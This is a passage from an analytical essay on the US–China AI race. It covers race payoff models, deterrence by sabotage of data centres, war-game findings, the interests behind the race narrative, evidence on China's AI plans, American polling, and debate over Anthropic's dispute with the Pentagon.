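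This argument is hard to escape by changing its assumptions. If AI brings only gradual military gains, a preventive war is less likely, but there is also less reason to race. The argument is less convincing to a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control would go ahead.

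Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that a state's choice affects what its rival does, because racing makes the rival more afraid and more likely to conclude that restraint is impossible. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. It might need to be many generations of AI ahead, and rivals could steal or sabotage its models long before it got that far ahead.

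Their payoff tables start from a normal prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer always better than restraint. Against a restrained rival, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and against a racing rival it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so racing never leaves it worse off, whatever the rival does. Their argument therefore depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race, or on cooperation having benefits of its own, and they argue for both.

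*The Manhattan Trap* uses numbers more favourable to restraint, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and someone who starts with different numbers can reason just as well and reach the opposite conclusion.

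Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about safety research depends on fewer invented numbers. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study, so slower progress would delay safety research too. That may be true for technical work, but better models do little to speed up laws and treaties.

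Rendall and his co-authors add that the United States could lose the race. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, so an American race might prompt it to start. Racing would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. They recommend sharing safety techniques with China, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

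### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

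The race model partly supports him. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But the lead grows only if the follower doesn't speed up just as much. And if the follower's enmity doubles to 1 because the follower now expects the leader to dominate it, the risk goes back up to 60%.

How a country talks about its lead could matter as much as how large the lead is. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. Amodei's 2026 plan still relies on democracies being ahead, but it is less threatening because they would use their lead to slow down together.

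Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead for safety work. In the race model, the leader does this automatically because it knows the risk and wants to avoid a disaster. A real government might not believe in the danger, or might prefer to use the time to get further ahead.

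Another argument for speed doesn't depend on who wins. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains essays on both sides of it. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states don't know what their rivals have and could start a war by mistake. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. They could both be right, since Kreps is worried about miscalculation and Brundage mainly about accidents and misuse. But Kreps's proposal requires openness, and states in a race tend to keep secrets.

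Openness can also backfire in the race model, where a team cuts its precautions when it sees that a rival is close. Ideally, states would learn whether a rival is keeping an agreement without learning how close it is to winning, but inspectors might find it hard to separate the two. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose arms control research they cite, are more doubtful. In the 2025 collection, they argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would see military and economic secrets. Their worry looks more realistic in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence are selling their models to ordinary businesses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI visibly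 different, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposed way to stop a race is mutual assured AI malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) likens this to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

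Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a state close to superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals, which might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to missile strikes on data centres. If every government believes the threats, nobody has to carry them out.

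Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI down for a while but not stop it. Even if missiles destroyed data centres, researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and with good enough algorithms developers may not need huge data centres. AI could also make computer networks so secure that cyberattacks stop working. States would then have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre because of faulty intelligence. They don't reject deterrence, though, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

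It's also uncertain whether governments would carry out the threat. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, thinks even AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons and keep critical systems offline. If so, a state that falls behind has less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller replies there that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still start a war.

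Mueller also points out that covert attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy is a problem for the sabotage plan too, because if a training run fails for no obvious reason, its owners might blame a software bug and start again.

Sabotage that only delays the leader could increase the risk of disaster. In the race model with an enmity of 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises that risk from 20% to 60%. Hendrycks and his co-authors want nobody to finish the race, so their plan avoids this problem if it works completely. If it works only partly, the race becomes closer and the rivals more hostile.

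Other RAND researchers would rather make coming second less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Making defeat less frightening fits the race model well. But in that model the leader cuts its precautions because the follower is afraid of losing, so resilience helps most in the country that is behind, and the United States, if it is ahead, should want China to feel safe.

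### War games

Some researchers have studied a race to superintelligence by watching people simulate one. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what its facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years.

Katzke and Futerman report that the teams that came second regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors explain that states not allied with the leader may see its AI as a threat to their existence unless a treaty already protects their autonomy. This supports the claim that a race could cause a war. It gives less support to deterrence by sabotage, because a threat can deter without leading to an attack.

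The games are weak evidence of how governments would behave. Players lose nothing if a simulated war turns nuclear, and the designers decide in advance how powerful AI can become. If the rules let the winner dominate the world, attacking the winner makes sense, but whether real AI would give anyone that power is a major point of disagreement. The findings also come from facilitators' experience, not a controlled experiment. Playing the same scenario many times, with and without a treaty, would show more clearly whether the treaty keeps the losers from attacking.

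## Who spreads the story of a race with China, and how well it fits

The race models assume that both sides want to win. Whether China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does is a question of fact that many Americans in industry and government have answered confidently on thin evidence.

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are in a contest to build the most powerful AI, and that one side will win. Hardly anyone disputes that American and Chinese companies compete, or that both governments want better AI for their armed forces. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says he thinks a stronger version of the narrative guides Washington. In this version, the race for AGI is decisive, the winner gets a permanent advantage, and the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips and technology.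 Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account is incomplete.

### How the story spread

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the story. Liu based much of an article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, on the paper. Hashim edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded two of the research groups that, by Liu's account, helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking about the race. Liu names these groups despite the shared funder, which is some reassurance about the article's independence.

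American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials that same year that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

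Facebook used the story of a race with China to resist regulation. AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which a news photographer photographed in April 2018. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He also testified that requiring consent for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

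Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their warning and adds, as a reason for it, that people who believe in a race are less likely to take precautions or talk to their rivals, whether or not the race is real.

The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the story official standing in 2021. It warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. After the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its executive director continued its work at a privately funded organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

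After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of President Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate for good. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. The Trump administration continued to describe a race, and opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Members of both parties agree. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at the same hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, using almost the same words about beating China.

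### What the speakers wanted

The table draws mainly on Liu's article. The last column shows interests, which are not proof of motive.

| Speaker | What the speaker used the story to support | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | More Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, export controls | Influence in Washington, and government business for companies like Google |
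| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Government funding in 2017; by 2025, faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Money, customers and cheaper training data |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | A bigger Pentagon AI budget and a five-point plan to win the "AI war" | Military contracts, including a $249 million deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | American dominance in AI and a bigger Pentagon AI budget | Military contracts, with a potential value of up to $10 billion |
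| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Tighter export controls and a coalition of democracies that stays ahead | Chinese competitors with fewer chips |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Opposition to AI safety laws, including a Californian bill that would have required safety tests | Lower costs for the AI companies his firm invests in |
| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Repeal of Biden's AI order, and exports of American chips and software | Higher returns on technology investments, which Liu lists as including Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI |

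Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant only government or military spending, because private investment is far higher in America. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he and Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterrence by sabotage. A proposal to stop anyone from finishing the race is hard to reconcile with the advertisement, although Wang could reply that the advertisement was about AI in general and the proposal about superintelligence.

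Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, in which the company linked every proposal to the rivalry. Some of the links are reasonable. For example, American data centres may need quicker permits if China can build power plants faster. Other links depend more on OpenAI's interests. Looser copyright rules would help American developers train models, but they would also transfer value from writers and artists to OpenAI, which the company would want even without competition from China.

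### One story, opposite policies

Amodei and Sacks both want to beat China, but they disagree about selling it chips. Amodei thinks China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, so he wants to keep advanced chips from it. Sacks thinks the United States wins if the world uses American technology. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than have China learn to make its own chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees with him.

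They disagree because they define winning differently. If the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, it makes little sense to sell chips, the most important input, to a rival. If the contest is for market share and AGI is far off, refusing to sell gives customers to competitors. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". A politician who says only that America must win the AI race could therefore support either selling the chips or withholding them.

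In 2021 CCIA, the trade association that later supported Anthropic in court, also argued that competition bills aimed at large technology companies would endanger national security and weaken American leadership. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials made similar arguments in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the industry. President Biden took the opposite view in an executive order that July, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own competition rules, as AI Now Institute points out, so American companies would not have been the only ones held back.

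### Belief and self-interest

Rendall and colleagues think some of the speakers in the table probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They also compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that were better informed than the public and had a private stake in confrontation overstated what a foreign rival was doing.

Consistency over time helps somewhat in telling belief from salesmanship. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese companies two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to court the Chinese government. His assessment of China may have changed, but Facebook's needs had changed too, because it now faced regulation at home after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Altman called regulation "essential" in 2023, and 15 months later he was lobbying against what AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation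 as a Barrier to Innovation* describes as a minor safety provision. By May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. Shortly after arguing in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to superintelligence, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. People who bet on their own forecasts usually believe them, so the fund is evidence that he is sincere. But he also profits when he persuades others to build more data centres.

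Greed alone does not fully explain the story's success, because some people who took the idea of a race to AGI seriously had much less of a commercial stake in it. Several of the officials behind the 2022 export controls had worked at research organisations, and one had studied existential risk at Oxford. Their careers benefited from the attention, but their main worry seems to have been what powerful AI could do in the wrong hands.

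A self-serving claim can also be true. A locksmith who warns of burglars wants to sell locks, but he may be right about the burglars. Whether China is racing has to be judged from evidence of what China is doing.

### What China plans and spends

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Official Chinese documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims to help the economy and cope with an ageing population by getting factories, hospitals and other organisations to use AI. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it.

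The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Liu that the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years.

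Official language is weak evidence on its own, because a government that was secretly racing would have good reasons to sound relaxed. Computing power is harder to hide. A state project to build AGI by the American method would need to pool the country's computing power, and Liu reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to do so.

American technology companies are spending far more on AI than their Chinese counterparts. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's yearly figure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly 37 times Alibaba's yearly figure, though that ratio exaggerates the gap between the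 countries because it compares four American companies with one Chinese one.

But low spending doesn't show a lack of ambition. Chan attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to American export controls and limited capital. The figures are better evidence that China is unlikely to win a contest of computing power alone than that it doesn't want to win one.

Chinese companies may also have chosen a different contest because they can't win the race to build the best model. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes China as quietly taking positions in the technology stack beneath the chips, cloud services and models that American policymakers watch. IST's *How China Builds AI Power* summarises a panel whose experts thought China's strength lay more in spreading AI through many industries than in frontier breakthroughs. If so, China could do very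 well economically without building the best model, and an American government that measured the race by model quality might not notice.

### The best evidence that China is racing

Several Chinese companies want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said so, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less computing power, and Anthropic accused three of them of copying Claude's abilities by distillation. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a congressional hearing at which the committee's chairman called Chinese smuggling of advanced AI chips a "pervasive threat". Companies that only wanted to put chatbots in factories would have less reason to go to this trouble, although they would still want good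 chips.

How much DeepSeek's goal of building AGI reveals about Chinese government policy depends on how much control the state has over companies. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes Chinese technology companies as effectively subordinate to the state, in which case DeepSeek could not pursue AGI for long without Beijing's approval. The experts on IST's panel instead saw organised competition among companies, local governments and laboratories, without central planning. If they are right, DeepSeek's goal may reveal no more about national policy than OpenAI's did in 2017.

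The state has taken some steps of its own. Amadori and colleagues point to Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment (roughly $140 billion) and to a Reuters report that Beijing had told leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Governments don't usually restrict the travel of people who work on ordinary industrial technology. The investment is weaker evidence of a race, because a bank can lend the money to makers of robots and factory software as easily as to a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

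The most hawkish reading is from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank. It argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, and therefore wants international rules that Americans would obey and Chinese companies would ignore. The suspicion has some basis, since the Soviet Union violated arms control agreements. But the argument is nearly impossible to refute, because it treats both Chinese opposition to regulation and Chinese support for it as ways of racing. The institute's worry is a good reason to insist on inspections in any agreement, though it isn't evidence about what China wants.

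Outsiders know least about the Chinese military. A US lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, but nothing comparable is available for China. Researchers linked to the Chinese army have adapted one of Meta's models, so there is clearly some demand. But armies want AI for drones, intelligence and logistics, none of which requires superintelligence. Chinese military buying would therefore confirm the weaker version of the race story, that the two countries compete in military technology, but not the stronger one, that they are racing to build superintelligence. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, covers military AI and still rejects the image of a race.

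In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors doubted that China was racing to superintelligence. They noted that neither China nor the United States had the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that the United States had itself loosened its chip controls, which would be odd in a race for survival.

On balance, the evidence fits a China that wants to stay close to the frontier and earn money from AI everywhere else better than one that has bet on reaching superintelligence first. That could change within a year or two, especially if Chinese leaders come to share the American view of what superintelligence would do. Amadori and colleagues quote an argument that the actual race to AGI is mainly among US companies. The commercial evidence supports this, since OpenAI cut its prices and released new models after Anthropic overtook it, not after anything China did.

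### Could the story make itself true?

In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, a false report that the other side is racing can be enough to start a race. Samm Sacks (not David Sacks), a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

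This is one anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible and works in both countries, since each government's hawks can quote the other's. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Liu did report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks about AI, which is one sign of movement toward cooperation.

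If the United States slowed down because it wrongly thought China wasn't racing, it could lose its lead before it noticed. But that mistake is easier to correct than wrongly believing China is racing, because a country with more chips and money can speed up again but can't easily calm a rival it has frightened into a crash programme.

### How common the story is

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, tried to measure the story's spread in its study *Mainframes*. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as "arms race" or "Sputnik moment". They also recorded whether the writer or speaker used the idea to explain events, used it to call for action, or criticised it.

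The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most of these articles used the idea only to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense, which matches Liu's history.

The study counted any competition, including between two companies, so the 2015 peak does not show that fear of China was already fading. The study also ends three years before ChatGPT was released. Its finding about who wanted action is more useful today, because the same groups are still the most vocal.

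### Does the wording change minds?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran with 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, while three groups of similar size each read a short news article. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated two statements, one favouring more military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China.

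The answers, published in full in GovAI (2019), barely differed:

| What people read after the opening | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 51% |

The Musk article had a real but modest effect on support for more military AI. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27%, but in the table agreement fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% probably refers to the average answer. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, or by just over a quarter. Most of the change came from a rise in the share who disagreed, from 14% to 20%.

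The appeal to stay ahead of China had no measurable effect on support for military AI, which counts against the view that talk of a race easily sways the public. But because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment measured only the effect of a further argument on people who had already heard of one, not the effect of hearing about a race for the first time. One short article is also much less exposure than years of speeches and advertisements.

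Participants didn't treat the two policies as alternatives either. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China.

### What Americans think now

Recent polls show broad but fairly shallow support for leading China. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important. Most of the difference probably comes from the scales used, since a 6 is barely above RAND's midpoint. About 44% of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%.

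Pew found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over considered leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. In the same survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although American developers have the strongest models. Years of warnings about China may have contributed to the belief that it is ahead, but the poll can't show that they did.

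Voters want both AI safety and a lead over China, but most choose safety when they have to pick one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. A survey by the same polling company a year earlier found a similar preference, along with majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, though this poll deserves less weight because the coalition wants stricter rules.

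Fear of China may not be people's main motive. RAND found that Americans who knew more about AI cared more about leading in it but were no more worried about China leading, which suggests they were thinking of the technology's benefits. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found that people who see AI as beneficial support its military uses substantially more. Unexpectedly, people who see more risk in AI were also more supportive.

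Voters therefore seem less convinced by the race story than the people who govern them are. Samm Sacks told Liu it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal done by attaching the word China to it. Politicians who invoke China to oppose safety rules can't assume that voters agree with them, but voters who prefer those rules may not care enough about AI to change how they vote.

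## AI as a weapon and AI as a tool: how the two framings argue

### From chips to bombs

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a longer version, in which the seller also brags that Boeing made the weapons' casings. Amodei was probably mocking the view, held by David Sacks, that the United States wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

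Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in the company. Amodei's willingness to insult an investor is some evidence that he meant what he said, although Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

Comparing AI chips to nuclear weapons implies that nobody should sell them to China, just as almost everyone agrees that nobody should sell North Korea a warhead at any price. The usual trade questions, such as how much the sale would earn or whether the buyer could get chips elsewhere, then hardly matter. But a chip is closer to an ingredient than to a weapon, because the same H200 can help train a model that breaks into power stations or one that sorts parcels. Uranium would be a better comparison, and countries do sell uranium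 to buyers who accept inspections.

### Ben Thompson's argument

Six weeks later, the technology analyst Ben Thompson turned the comparison against Amodei. Hegseth had just announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson considers what would follow if Amodei's words were literally true:

1. AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, or soon will be.
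2. No state tolerates a private company that can veto the state's use of such power.
3. Anthropic must therefore submit to the US government, or the government will break it.

Thompson takes the claim about AI's power from Amodei and says it is a forecast, since current models obviously don't rival the US military. He argues from foreign policy that international law is only as strong as whoever enforces it, and that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. He thinks a company with something as powerful as nuclear weapons would be similarly hard to control. Submitting to the government would mean Anthropic leaving decisions about military use to Congress and the president. If Anthropic doesn't submit, he expects the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

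All of this describes how Thompson thinks states behave. He moves to a recommendation when he writes that an independent power structure "simply isn't tolerable" and that Anthropic needs to align itself with reality. "Isn't tolerable" could mean that governments won't put up with such a structure or that they shouldn't, and his argument about how states behave supports only the first. His separate reason for the recommendation is that voters choose the president and Congress, but nobody elected Amodei. He also says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and that new laws should deal with AI surveillance.

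Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes the same distinction and accuses Thompson of slipping from one claim to the other. A mugging on a certain street may be predictable without being acceptable.

Even as a prediction, the argument leaves out regulation. Private companies run American nuclear power stations under a federal regulator, which neither destroys them nor lets them do as they like. Congress could set rules for every AI developer and every military user. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, complains that Congress was absent from the whole dispute. Thompson wants Anthropic to defer to Congress and the president, but only the executive branch had made any demands.

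Wiblin also doubts that Thompson's argument explains what the government did. If officials had concluded that companies were building private nuclear weapons, he would expect them to regulate the whole industry, protect the designs from Chinese spies, ask Congress for new powers and try to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company and signed contracts with its competitors, even though those companies would be just as dangerous if Thompson were right. Thompson's argument doesn't fit this government well, though it may describe what a future one would do.

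### Did the safety warnings backfire?

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, blames Anthropic for some of its own trouble. The company spent years warning that AI was dangerous enough to need non-proliferation controls to stop it from spreading. A government can accept that warning and still reject AI companies as the right people to look after the technology.

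This argument is logically hard to dispute, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. The Pentagon's memo was mostly about Anthropic's terms and behaviour, and an official could make the same complaints about a company that supplied radios. The warnings seem to have been more useful to commentators defending the Pentagon than to the Pentagon itself.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz imagines President Truman in 1945, about to order an invasion of Japan that could cause millions of casualties. Truman gets a call from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in this version of history runs McBombalds, a private company that sells fast food and weapons and has two atomic bombs in stock. The bombs contain a switch that disarms them near cities, but McBombalds can turn the switch off and keeps an arsenal of its own. Torenberg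 thinks that once such a weapon exists, the only question is whom to trust with it, and that critics of the government have to name someone better.

The story makes Anthropic's position look absurd partly because McBombalds is the only seller, but the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI on the day of Anthropic's deadline. McBombalds also has a device that physically stops its customer, while Anthropic had only contract terms and no technical way to enforce them. The private arsenal is a better parallel, since Anthropic keeps a copy of every model it sells. But OpenAI and Google do too, so a government worried about private arsenals would also have to worry about theirs.

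### A bomb or an industrial revolution?

Dwarkesh Patel agrees with Thompson that it is strange for private companies to be in charge of such a powerful technology, but he doesn't think the government would be better. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), he argues that AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy, than like a bomb, which does one thing. Factories made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, so by Thompson's reasoning governments could have seized any factory they wanted and punished any owner who objected. Free countries instead restricted particular weapons and left most factories alone. Patel would do the same with AI, banning destructive uses such as cyberattacks without giving the state control of the technology.

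Patel also objects that the Pentagon didn't need to coerce this company, because several companies can build frontier models. He calls this his crux. He agrees that if one developer got so far ahead that it could take over the world, it should not be a private company. He and Thompson therefore disagree partly about how many frontier developers there will be.

Industrialisation is a less comforting precedent than Patel suggests. Countries agreed in 1925 to ban chemical weapons in war, after armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War. Banning uses one at a time is reasonable if the first disaster is small enough to survive.

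Patel also worries about mass surveillance, although he thinks a government in control of AI could do much worse. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. He estimates that having a model look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $315 per camera a year, or roughly $30 billion in total. This assumes that each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the small units of data by which developers charge, at 10 cents per million tokens. Patel says the price of a given level of AI falls by a factor of ten each year, so by 2029 the same surveillance would cost about $30 million, less than many cities spend on police. Such a system could do lasting damage to a democracy, though nobody would call it a bomb. Patel thinks Anthropic's refusal helps to set a norm but can't prevent this surveillance, because freely available models will soon be good enough to carry it out. He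 concludes that the protection has to come from laws on what governments may do.

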